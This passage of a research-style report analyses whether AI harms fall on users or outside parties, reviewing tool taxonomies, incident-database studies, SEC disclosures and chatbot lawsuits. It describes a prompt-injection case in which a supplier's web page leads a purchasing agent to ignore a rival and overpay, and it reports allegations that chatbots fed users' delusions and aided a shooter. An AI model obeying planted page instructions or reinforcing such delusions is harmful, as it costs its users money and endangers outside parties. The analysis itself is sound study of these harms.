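Alcohol ranks first because of the harm it does to other people. Critics have objected that the weights decide the ranking, and the table shows that they can. Crack overtakes alcohol if harm to others gets less than about 38% of the weight the panel gave it. Nutt and colleagues had already noted that only large changes in the weights would reorder the list, but people do disagree about the weights by large amounts, and more data about the drugs would not settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks adults are entitled to damage their own health might ignore the first column, harm to users, and would then rate alcohol more than twice as harmful as heroin.

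Publishing the two scores therefore seems better than publishing only the total, because readers who disagree with the panel can apply their own weights, as in the table. Likewise, a regulator who saw only a combined score for an AI model couldn't tell whether it mainly endangered its users or outside parties.

The scores also combine how dangerous a drug is with how many people take it. Alcohol does so much harm to others partly because so many people drink. A chatbot with a billion users could likewise do more total harm to strangers than a specialised hacking model with fifty, even if each conversation were much safer. Harm per user is the relevant measure for deciding who may have access to a model, and total harm for deciding where to spend a safety budget.

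### What an agent's tools can change

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that separates AI capabilities' harms to users from their harms to others, as Nutt and colleagues did for drugs, or one that also records whose systems the AI acts on. Several schemes do part of this. Those with the most data behind them classify the tools that AI agents use, which are functions an agent can call to do things such as search the web or send an email.

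The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which came out of its workshop for about 140 experts, divides tools into three types. Perception tools let a model take in information, reasoning tools help it plan or calculate, and action tools let it affect its environment directly.

Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, applied this scheme in *How are AI agents used?* to 177,436 tools collected from public software repositories. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol, currently the main open standard for connecting tools to agents. Searching Ticketmaster for tickets counts as perception, working through a biomedical research question as reasoning, and sending cryptocurrency as action. An AI model sorted the tools. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the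 model 81% of the time.

About half of the published tools only perceive, 36% act and 13% reason. However, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers started downloading tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

The "action" class includes editing files and running code, so a tool that edits a document on its user's laptop is in the same class as one that emails a stranger. Software development accounts for about 90% of downloads, and much of that work presumably takes place in the user's own files. Outward-acting tools are only some of the action tools, so 65% is best treated as an upper limit on their share, not as evidence that agents now spend most of their time changing other people's systems.

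The download figures are also rough. Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (the packages that tools come in). The records count installations, not uses, and the calculation assumes that anyone who installs a package uses every tool in it. The figures may reflect what developers are trying out more than what businesses rely on.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to place. An agent with a browser can change its user's own settings or post on a stranger's website, and the browser tool's description doesn't show which it will do. Such tools made up about half of downloads by early 2026, and Stein concedes that the method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with them. People also found these tools harder to identify. Six experts judging whether packages were general-purpose or narrow agreed with the AI model only 72% of the time.

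Payments provide the clearest evidence about outward action. Stein placed payment tools on a scale: reading payment records, creating a request for payment, paying through a company such as PayPal, and transferring the money directly. The number of packages that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A payment changes an account that belongs to someone else, but the loss may still fall on the user, as it did with the unwanted flight to Japan.

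Stein also matches each tool to an occupation to rate how much is at stake when an agent acts. The ratings come from an American survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, so one number covers effects on both groups. When a firm gives the work to an agent, the employer is the user and most of the "other people" are outside parties. If the survey asked about them separately, researchers could give every tool two scores, much as Nutt and colleagues did for drugs. The scores would be crude, because a tool for accountants doesn't necessarily do the most consequential part of an accountant's job. Stein found, for example, that medical tools typically process images and don't authorise prescriptions.

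NIST's second scheme sorts by what a tool has permission to do and by whether it works in a trusted environment.

| | Can only read | Can make limited changes | Can make changes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Looking things up in a chosen set of documents | Using one particular application | A coding agent in a trusted repository |
| **Untrusted environment** | Researching a question on the open web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

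This distinction is based on trust, so it differs from the similar one between the user's affairs and other people's systems, which is based on ownership. A user's own inbox contains messages from strangers, any of which could include instructions meant to hijack the agent. A hospital's patient database may be a trustworthy source of information, but a mistake the agent makes in it could kill a patient. The rows of the table describe the danger to the agent from its surroundings, rather than the danger it poses to them. Participants in NIST's workshop suggested combining several classifications, and ownership would be a sensible one to add.

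*Capability Risks*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), lists 45 risks of AI agents under three kinds of capability. Cognitive capabilities include planning and choosing tools. Interaction capabilities include conversation, official communications, business transactions and computer use. Operational capabilities include running code and managing files. An agent deleting a database is an operational risk, under file and data management.

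The interaction group includes both a toxic reply to the user and a malicious email to someone else, so it doesn't isolate harm to outside parties. Under official communications, GovTech cites a chatbot that people persuaded to sell them new Chevrolets for $1, where the potential loser was the business that had deployed it. Leaks of personal data appear under at least five capabilities, from conversation to file management. This repetition is useful to an engineer, who has to block each route in a different way, but the route matters little to a person whose medical records have leaked.

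### How many people stand in the way

Classifying tools does little to identify dangerous advice, because a chatbot can give it without using any tools. Summers and Coronado (2023) propose a test that could cover such advice in *On Defining "Killer AI"*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University about AI systems that lead to physical harm or death. They count the human "reactions" between a system's output and the harm, meaning steps that somebody has to decide to take. If the number is below a threshold, they consider the system directly responsible.

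The threshold rises with the severity of the harm. Summers and Coronado rank severity in four steps: injury to one or a few people, injury to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. A system that could contribute to a massacre therefore remains responsible even when several human decisions separate it from the deaths.

Summers and Coronado cite an experiment in which a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Two reactions would have to follow before anyone died, because somebody would have to make the weapon and somebody would have to use it. They count one reaction in the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life in 2017 after Instagram and Pinterest had shown her large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. They don't count her distress as a separate step, because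 she didn't choose it. Physical systems such as self-driving cars can kill without any reaction.

The test has two practical weaknesses. Summers and Coronado don't put numbers on the thresholds, which they would leave to a committee of developers, academics and legislators to consider case by case. The counting is also unreliable. They group steps that can happen in any order, and so treat making a chemical weapon as a single reaction, because a person could find a laboratory before or after buying the chemicals. But a person must buy the chemicals before mixing them, so by the same rule buying and mixing should be two reactions, which makes three in all. A developer's lawyer could keep dividing the plot into smaller steps until the model was no longer responsible.

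The number of reactions also doesn't show who gets hurt. A user's suicide involves one reaction and a chemical attack on strangers involves two, while a self-driving car can kill either its passenger or a pedestrian with none. The test's rising threshold is more useful. A scheme based on tools would put a chatbot's advice on chemical weapons in a mild class, if it covered the advice at all, whereas Summers and Coronado give such advice their closest attention because so many people could die.

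People can also intervene by supervising the AI while it works. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes sorting agents by how much control the user keeps. Its five levels run from simple agents with narrow tasks to agents that decide what to do and do it with minimal human involvement. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how much access it has to outside environments.

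The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility passes to the company behind the technology. Interface would similarly leave most liability with the user at the lower levels and shift it towards developers at the higher ones, but it is inconsistent about where the shift begins. In its summary, responsibility starts to move at Level 3, but a later passage groups Level 3 with the agents whose users are still in charge.

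Interface prefers sorting by autonomy to two alternatives. Measures of capability, such as test scores or the computing power used in training, don't show how people use a system or how closely they watch it. Rules for particular uses, such as hiring, are awkward to apply to a general-purpose model. Both objections are fair, and they would also apply to sorting by who is harmed if it looked only at the model. But researchers haven't yet worked out how to test for autonomy realistically.

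Autonomy is much more useful for dividing responsibility between users and developers than for identifying victims. A fully autonomous agent that sorts family photographs would be near the top of the autonomy scale, although it could hardly hurt anyone but its owner. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen would be at the bottom, so most of the liability would rest with the user, who couldn't compensate the victims of an epidemic.

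The two ideas could work well together. Interface worries that users will deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they know that somebody else will pay for the damage. That risk is greatest when the agent can reach other people's systems, because users have good reason to protect their own files regardless of the law, but much less reason to protect a stranger's.

### Harms outside the arrangement

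Two other schemes borrow the idea of an externality from economics. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) divides the harms of AI into direct harms and negative externalities. As the first section explained, it divides them by cause, so any harm that results from a model's outputs or actions is direct.

The direct harms therefore fall on both users and outside parties. The content safety group contains both self-harm and dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons, while another group contains cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The negative externalities come from making and running the hardware, and from wider effects such as inequality and conflict between countries. Almost all of these fall on outside parties, so a reader can guess who suffers a harm if it is classed as a negative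 externality, but not if it is classed as direct.

Gipiškis and colleagues make another distinction that is more useful here, between capabilities inherent in a model and extrinsic ones, which the model gets from external tools. Writing a convincing email is a self-contained capability, but once somebody connects the model to an email account, it can act on the outside world without being retrained. A classification of models alone would miss this change, so the developer or deployer would have to reclassify the system whenever it gained a tool.

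They conclude that there is no obviously best way to organise a list of risks, and that completeness matters more. That is reasonable for the checklist they set out to write, because an engineer can still find a risk under an odd heading. The headings matter more when they determine who pays for an accident.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, come closer to sorting by victim. They distinguish an "externality of inference", where what a system learns about one person affects somebody else, from an "externality of action", where a system's actions affect people who had no part in authorising them. An example of the first is a lender's model that might learn from a few borrowers that people on a certain street tend to default, and then charge their neighbours more.

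The main example is a manufacturer's purchasing agent, which is allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 Indian rupees each. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and buys from the only supplier it still treats as available, at 20% above the market price, forty times before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the manufacturer would overpay by about 333,000 rupees.

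Darapaneni and colleagues list those affected as the supplier, the rival, the manufacturer and possibly its workers, and state that none of them was a party to the decision to delegate. But the manufacturer was a party to it, because it authorised the agent, so its loss of 333,000 rupees is a loss to the user. The rival's lost sales are harm to an outside party. So is any injury to workers if the overpriced goods are unsafe, unless the workers count as part of the firm. The example shows how easily a discussion of third parties can count the user's own losses as harm to others.

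They also emphasise how quickly an agent can repeat a mistake. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but an agent may go on placing them until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. They build this into a model of how many of an agent's actions an organisation should check. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action and *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action before errors spread. A further number, *β*, measures how much errors spread when later actions build on earlier ones. The expected cost per action is:

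*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

The first part is the cost of reviewing and the second is the cost of harm. The total is lowest when *a* equals (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), if that value is between 0 and 1. If an unreviewed action does more harm than a review costs, the organisation should review everything.

The model is an illustration, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *h* or *β* in a real deployment. They also don't specify whose harm *h* includes, which is very important. Suppose that a review costs $10, *β* is 1.5 (as in their illustration), and an unreviewed action does $8 of expected harm, $3 to the organisation and $5 to strangers.

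| Harm that the organisation counts | Share of actions it leaves unreviewed | Total cost per action, including harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| All of it ($8) | 8% | $9.92 |
| Only its own ($3) | 78% | $15.70 |

An organisation that ignores strangers would skip more than three-quarters of the reviews, and the total cost would rise by more than half. The same problem appears in the economics of tort. The calculation leaves out any benefits to strangers, and Darapaneni and colleagues admit the same gap in their own account.

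They see two obstacles to making anyone pay. The first is that several parties contribute to a loss like the manufacturer's, including the supplier that planted the text, the developer whose model followed it and the firm that checked its orders only once a month. The second is that a court can divide the blame only if someone recorded what the agent read, decided and did. Without such records, a legal distinction between users and outside parties may be of little help to a victim who can't show which agent caused the damage.

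### The same four cases under each scheme

The differences between the schemes are clearest when they are applied to the same events, so this table uses the four cases that earlier distinguished who is harmed from whose systems the AI acts on. The first two cases harm the user and the last two harm outside parties.

| Scheme | Agent deletes its owner's inbox | Agent buys its user an unwanted flight | Chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen | Agent breaks into a company's network |
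|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Action | Action | No tool needed | Action |
| GovTech | File and data management | Business transactions | Conversation | Code execution |
| Summers and Coronado | Not covered | Not covered | Two reactions, many deaths | Not covered |
| Interface | Depends on the user's control | Depends on the user's control | Low autonomy | Depends on the user's control |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Direct harm | Direct harm | Direct harm | Direct harm |
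| Darapaneni and colleagues, leaving out the user's own losses | No externality | No externality | No externality of action | Externality of action |

Only the externality of action separates the break-in from the two cases that harm the user, and only once it is corrected to exclude the user's own losses. It also leaves out the pathogen, because a person carries out the attack. Summers and Coronado single out the pathogen as exceptionally serious, but they don't cover stolen data or wasted money.

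Someone designing a full classification could take the type of action from Stein, the adjustment for severity from Summers and Coronado, and the concern for people who never authorised the agent from Darapaneni and colleagues. The designer would still have to record who owns the files, accounts or systems that the AI changes, and whether the people at risk agreed to its use. Ownership would be fairly easy to record for a tool that only sends payments from one person's wallet, but much harder for a browser, which an agent can use to check its owner's bank balance and then fill in a form on a stranger's website.

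## Who is harmed in recorded AI incidents?

None of those schemes shows how often AI harms its users and how often it harms other people. Researchers have tried to count both using databases of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. Three widely used public databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The results conflict. One study of generative AI found that most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system, while an earlier study of AI in general found that most harmed the user.

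### Harm from generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 generative AI incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, where people submit and review the entries, and left out the OECD's incident monitor because software compiles it. For each incident, they recorded up to two groups of victims, up to two kinds of harm and every contributing failure. Two researchers trained on a random tenth of the incidents, classified the rest independently and discussed their disagreements.

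One classification divides victims by whether they had "directly and intentionally" interacted with the system. The first group includes individual users, organisations that used the system, and its developers and deployers. The second includes other individuals, other organisations, communities (such as visual artists) and society as a whole. This is close to the distinction between users and outside parties, except that a company embarrassed by its own chatbot counts as having interacted with it. A person who answers a call from a cloned voice belongs to the second group because they hear the AI's output without having chosen to use it.

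The "overwhelming majority" of incidents harmed people or groups that hadn't interacted with the system. Li and colleagues rank the groups in a chart without giving a percentage for each. Individuals other than the user come first, then society, then individual users. Developers and deployers come last.

The study's most common category, harm to autonomy, mainly covers impersonation and the unauthorised use of someone's work or likeness. It accounts for 178 of the 802 harms recorded, and in all but one case it fell on individuals or organisations other than the user. Another 106 harms were political or economic, mostly attempts to manipulate politics, and all but one of these fell on society. Together, these two categories make up 35% of the total. Damage to reputation was the only category that tended to fall on people who had interacted with the system.

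Nine of the 802 harms were physical, including five deaths. These are far too few cases to estimate the danger from a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

The cause of an incident is a good guide to who is harmed. This table lists four of the most common causes, and an incident can count under more than one.

| What went wrong | Number of incidents | Example | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
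| Malicious use | 198 | Fraudsters imitate a company's executive with a deepfake, a realistic fake recording | The company |
| Questionable collection or use of data | 86 | OpenAI transcribes over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 | People who made the videos |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Somebody uses AI-generated art in place of an artist's work | Artists |
| Hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact | 56 | A lawyer cites court cases that ChatGPT invented | The lawyer and the client |

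Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents. Its most common form was deepfakes, which people used to run scams, spread false stories about politicians and depict people in pornography without their knowledge. Harm to people who hadn't interacted with the system usually came from malicious or unwelcome use, while harm to those who had came most often from hallucination.

Li and colleagues conclude that testing what a model can do mostly protects its users. A test for hallucination, for example, helps the person who relies on the answers, but a deepfake generator that works perfectly can still seriously harm someone who never used it. Protecting outsiders also requires studying how people use the system, which is sometimes hard for a developer to see. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the model behind an app that makes fake nude images, it was an open-source model such as Stable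 Diffusion, which people can run without going through the developer.

They also argue that outsiders bear most of the harm while users get most of the benefits. The incident records support the claim about harm much better than the claim about benefits, because people don't file incident reports when AI helps outsiders.

Some of the classifications are debatable. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth (2025) count a Colorado lawyer who relied on cases invented by ChatGPT as a user, and the lawyer's client as someone beyond the user. The client is in much the same position as the hospital patient whose doctor uses a diagnostic tool. If such people had a separate class, fewer victims would count as complete strangers.

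In another of their examples, two men in China used deepfake videos to fool a government facial recognition system and issue fake invoices. The tax department lost about 500 million yuan ($76 million). Li and Bickersteth classify the department as an outside organisation because they blame the deepfake software. If they had blamed the facial recognition system for being so easy to fool, the department would have counted as its deployer instead of an outside organisation.

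### Why an earlier study found the opposite

*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents by the type of harm, its origin and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the AI system, and that most of the harm wasn't malicious. Both studies found that harm to autonomy was the most common kind.

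Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the technology. Velázquez and colleagues looked at many kinds of AI, most of which are hard to use against a particular stranger. A scammer can't use a film recommendation system to defraud a pensioner, for example, as they could with a cloned voice.

Li and colleagues' own data provide some evidence for this explanation. Hallucination was a common cause of harm from systems that produce text, which accounted for 44% of the incidents. For systems that produce images, video, audio or a mixture, the most common cause was malicious use. In MIT's tracker of AI incidents, image, voice and video generators have grown rapidly since 2022, to about half of reported incidents, and the share of incidents caused deliberately rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A study of older incidents would therefore include fewer deepfakes, whatever rules the researchers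 used.

Deepfakes have remained prominent since Li and colleagues' study. The AI Incident Database's (2026) roundup of reports from November 2025 to January 2026 describes clusters of impersonation scams and of nonconsensual sexual images, including seven incidents involving children at schools.

The rules for classifying victims could also explain part of the conflict. When a court uses COMPAS to score a defendant's risk, the software processes the defendant's answers and produces a result about the defendant, so a language model might well classify the defendant as "directly interacting" with it. Li and colleagues' definition requires intention, so the defendant would probably count as an outsider under it. Older kinds of AI produce many cases like this, because banks, employers and governments use them to make decisions about people.

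Li and colleagues' rules may also exaggerate harm to outsiders. When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, they kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. They were therefore more likely to leave out harm to a single user than harm to society.

They support their explanation with *Not My Voice!*, which examined 35 incidents involving speech generators from 2019 to 2023. The study found that most kinds of harm arose among people who suffered because of a speech generator but may never have interacted with one. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the finding is about kinds of harm, so a kind that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred ten times. The sample of 35 incidents is also small.

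*Not My Voice!* uses "interact" in a third sense that includes people deceived by a synthetic voice. In a swatting attack, for example, someone uses a synthetic voice to report a fake emergency, and armed police enter an innocent person's home. The officers count as interacting with the speech generator because they listened to it. Since neither they nor the resident directed the system, this report treats them all as outside parties. Reclassifying the officers would raise the share of harm to outsiders, which slightly strengthens Li and colleagues' case.

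| | Velázquez and colleagues | *Not My Voice!* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of AI** | Many types | Speech generators | Generative AI |
| **Number of incidents** | 639 | 35 | 499 |
| **Who classified them** | Language models | Researchers | Researchers |
| **Who counts as interacting** | The individual directly interacting | Includes people whom a synthetic voice deceives | Only those who interact directly and on purpose |
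| **Where most harm fell** | The person interacting | People who suffer because of the system | People and groups not interacting |

Differences in technology probably explain much of the conflict between the studies. The studies also disagree about malice, which has little to do with the meaning of "interacting". This disagreement is in the direction we would expect if generative AI were easier to use against other people. But the remaining difference could easily come from the studies' rules, and measuring their effect would require applying one set of rules to both collections of incidents. Mixing different technologies also complicates other research. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that the AI Incident Database's lack of structure makes it very difficult to see patterns across the whole collection.

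### What companies tell their investors

Tort economics predicts that companies will neglect outsiders' losses unless someone makes them pay. Incident databases seldom record what an incident cost the company, but filings with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can provide indirect evidence. Companies that file with the SEC must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If harm to outsiders regularly cost companies a lot, their filings should warn about it.

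In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from the three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, with 18,229 of these filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI involved. AI models sorted the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. For 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could check whether the company had warned about that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

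In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told one of its users, a student, to die. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms harmed outside parties by cutting traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors about the type of risk in the chatbot case both before and after the incident, but it never mentioned the type of risk in the Turkish case.

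Overall, companies failed to mention the relevant type of risk, before or after, in half of the 1,901 incidents. The share depended on who suffered:

| Who was harmed | Incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

Disclosure depended even more on the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 67% of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They had done so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, 29% of social system harms counted as disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in reality.

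When companies do warn about AI risks, they often describe harm to themselves. Of the 383 disclosed incidents in a broad category of AI failures and limitations, 245 matched warnings that mentioned only harm to the company, such as legal liability or lost revenue.

Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern by who can hold a company accountable. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or stop using its services. When many false stories damage public debate, they harm everyone a little but rarely give any one person a claim. Fraud also fits this explanation. Companies never disclosed the type of risk in 42% of fraud cases, such as deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI incidents, also found that the likelihood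 of a response depends heavily on who was harmed.

This is consistent with the idea that companies don't bear outsiders' losses, but it isn't a direct test, because the study's data cover what companies disclosed and not what the incidents cost them. If a company never mentioned a risk, the harm may have cost it nothing, a great deal that it kept quiet about, or too little to matter to investors in a very large company. Amazon had warned about the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72, even though some of those incidents harmed their own users.

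A warning doesn't prove that an incident was expensive either. The share of companies that disclosed any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, but only 6% of new types of warning followed a similar incident at the same company within the previous year. Companies seem to have been reacting to general concern about AI after ChatGPT's release. Many warnings are also vague, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed."

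Allmendinger and colleagues also did not record whether the victims were users. A harmed individual could be a student using a chatbot or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Harm to society falls largely on outside parties, so the 78% figure gives some information about them, but the 41% figure combines users and outside parties.

Companies' filings cover some harms to outsiders. In 2018, a researcher found that Microsoft's emotion recognition software read more negative emotions in photographs of black basketball players than in those of white players. The players hadn't used the software, yet Microsoft had already warned investors that its data might "contain biased information". Across all the companies, the share of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped groups of people that went undisclosed fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms, the share fell only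 from 99% to 96%. Disclosure may therefore be more closely tied to whether anyone can hold the company to account than to whether the victim was a user.

The 2% figure is also sensitive to how closely a warning has to match the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories:

| What counts as a matching warning | Undisclosed system failures | Undisclosed social system harms |
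|---|---|---|
| One about the same type of risk (24 types) | 33% | 98% |
| One about the same broad area of risk (7 areas) | 33% | 58% |
| One about any harm from AI | 20% | 33% |

They prefer the narrowest match because a broader one would count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to public information. That is reasonable, and social system harms are disclosed less under every measure they use. But how much less depends on what one judges a warning to cover.

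The matched sample also underrepresents misuse, which dominates Li and colleagues' study. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents, partly because reports often don't identify the company that provided or deployed the AI. The study also leaves out companies without SEC filings to compare, including OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any company that did file except Alphabet.

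### What the databases leave out

All of these studies depend on harms that someone noticed and reported. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds incidents in news coverage, through a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The monitor supplied about two-thirds of Allmendinger and colleagues' incidents. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found that developers and users report too little.

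Journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake of a celebrity than an office worker who quietly corrects a chatbot's mistake. Li and colleagues note that people may also hide the harm when they weren't supposed to be using AI at work. Uneven reporting could change which group appears to suffer most. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, but suppose a database contains 90 incidents that harmed outsiders and 10 that harmed users. If the press reports one in ten harms to outsiders but only one in a hundred harms to users, the real numbers are 900 and 1,000, so users are harmed more often.

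The two databases that Li and colleagues used can also miss slow harms, because both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. A person who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, loses touch with friends or stops thinking critically may never appear in them. Li and colleagues suggest that such harms may fall largely on users, in which case the databases understate the danger to users. Other slow harms, such as environmental damage and the declining value of artists' work, fall on outsiders, so it is hard to tell which group's harms are undercounted more.

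Some of the recorded harms may not have happened. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether an incident had done any damage, they imagined the worst case and classified that. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered greatly. They applied the same rule to potential harm to society, where damage is often harder to confirm. *Not My Voice!* includes two incidents in which journalists cloned their own voices to show that banks and tax offices could be fooled, although nobody lost anything. Allmendinger and colleagues were stricter and excluded any OECD monitor reports in which no harm had occurred.

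The databases also don't count the times that people used AI and nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of harm per use. Suppose that 100 recorded harms come from 10,000 uses of a face-swapping app and another 100 come from a billion conversations with a chatbot. The two products would look equally dangerous in a database, but the app would be 100,000 times as dangerous per use.

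Without an adjustment for how much AI is used, a rise in recorded harm to outsiders could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to them, or only that more people are using it. Aviation statistics can make this adjustment by measuring deaths per passenger mile, which have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database.

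## Can one capability be placed on one side of the line?

An incident database can sort harms by victim because the harms have already happened, but classifying a capability this way requires predicting who will be harmed. A murder-suicide in Connecticut shows how hard that can be. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Representatives of both estates are suing OpenAI over those conversations, one for the death of a user and the other for the death of an outside party.

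### Conversations before a death

Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The estate says the chatbot eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. The bank acting for Adams's estate makes similar allegations in its own suit, which Fortune (2025) described as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. Both estates make the same legal claims, including strict liability and negligence.

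OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate, or at least pause it, because the suit over the death of his mother, Adams, was already under way in a California state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged "third-party harm" in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. The estates' claims that OpenAI failed to warn people also depend on which risks the company knew about, and it may have known about the risk of one kind of harm but not the other.

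That reasoning gives some support to sorting by victim, but it separates harms rather than capabilities. A developer listing ChatGPT's capabilities in 2024 would have had one entry for long, supportive conversation and perhaps another for remembering what a user said last week. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, alleges that this memory helped reinforce his delusions. Parents whose children were the users also worry about memory. Garcia (2025), whose 14-year-old son died after using a different company's chatbot, told the US Senate that it "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

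Before these cases, most people who saw any danger in conversation would probably have classed it as a danger to the user. Some of the best-known lawsuits do involve alleged harm to users, but others involve alleged harm to outside parties. No court appears to have ruled on fault in any of them.

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Who died | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Sewell Setzer, 14 | The user | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case |
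| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Adam Raine, 16 | The user | Awaiting trial in a San Francisco state court |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Soelberg | The user, after killing his mother | Active in federal court |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Soelberg | The user's mother | Awaiting trial in the same San Francisco court as *Raine* |
| Florida State University suits | Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman | Two people on campus | The first family sued in May 2026, and a survivor followed in August |

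The rulings so far have been about other matters. In *Garcia*, AP reported that a judge let the case proceed in May 2025 after rejecting, for the time being, the company's argument that the First Amendment protects its chatbots. She did not decide whether a chatbot caused the boy's death, and because the case settled, no court will unless somebody reopens it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) noted that the parties had 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause for reopening the case. In *Lyons*, the April ruling denied a motion to dismiss, as Hagens Berman lists it, but the judge decided only that the federal case needn't wait for the state one.

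*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order, groups the *Raine* case with the one over Adams's death. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the judges who organise the courts' work found that the suits share questions of law and fact, including whether GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT involved, is a defective product. So California is handling the death of a user and the killing of an outside party together in pretrial proceedings.

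The Florida case poses a different problem for the classification. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. PBS reported that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT gave the shooter information about guns and ammunition and about the time and place that would put the most people at risk. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, is suing OpenAI, which denies any wrongdoing. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into the company, according to Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*.

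Much of that information is harmless when other people use it. A student who wants a quiet lunch might also ask when the campus is busiest. A developer could classify advice on weapons as dangerous to outside parties, but could hardly classify advice on crowds that way. Chabba's family also alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" the gunman's delusions, and Soelberg's estate makes a similar allegation about a suicide.

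Plaintiffs keep filing suits of this sort. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reported the August case. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) covers claims that the company could have prevented a mass shooting. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes an allegation that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan for murdering him. These are all allegations, and a lawyer has every reason to exaggerate a chatbot's part in a killing. But even if the plaintiffs lose every case, a developer can no longer assume that a conversation endangers only the person having it.

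### Pictures of other people

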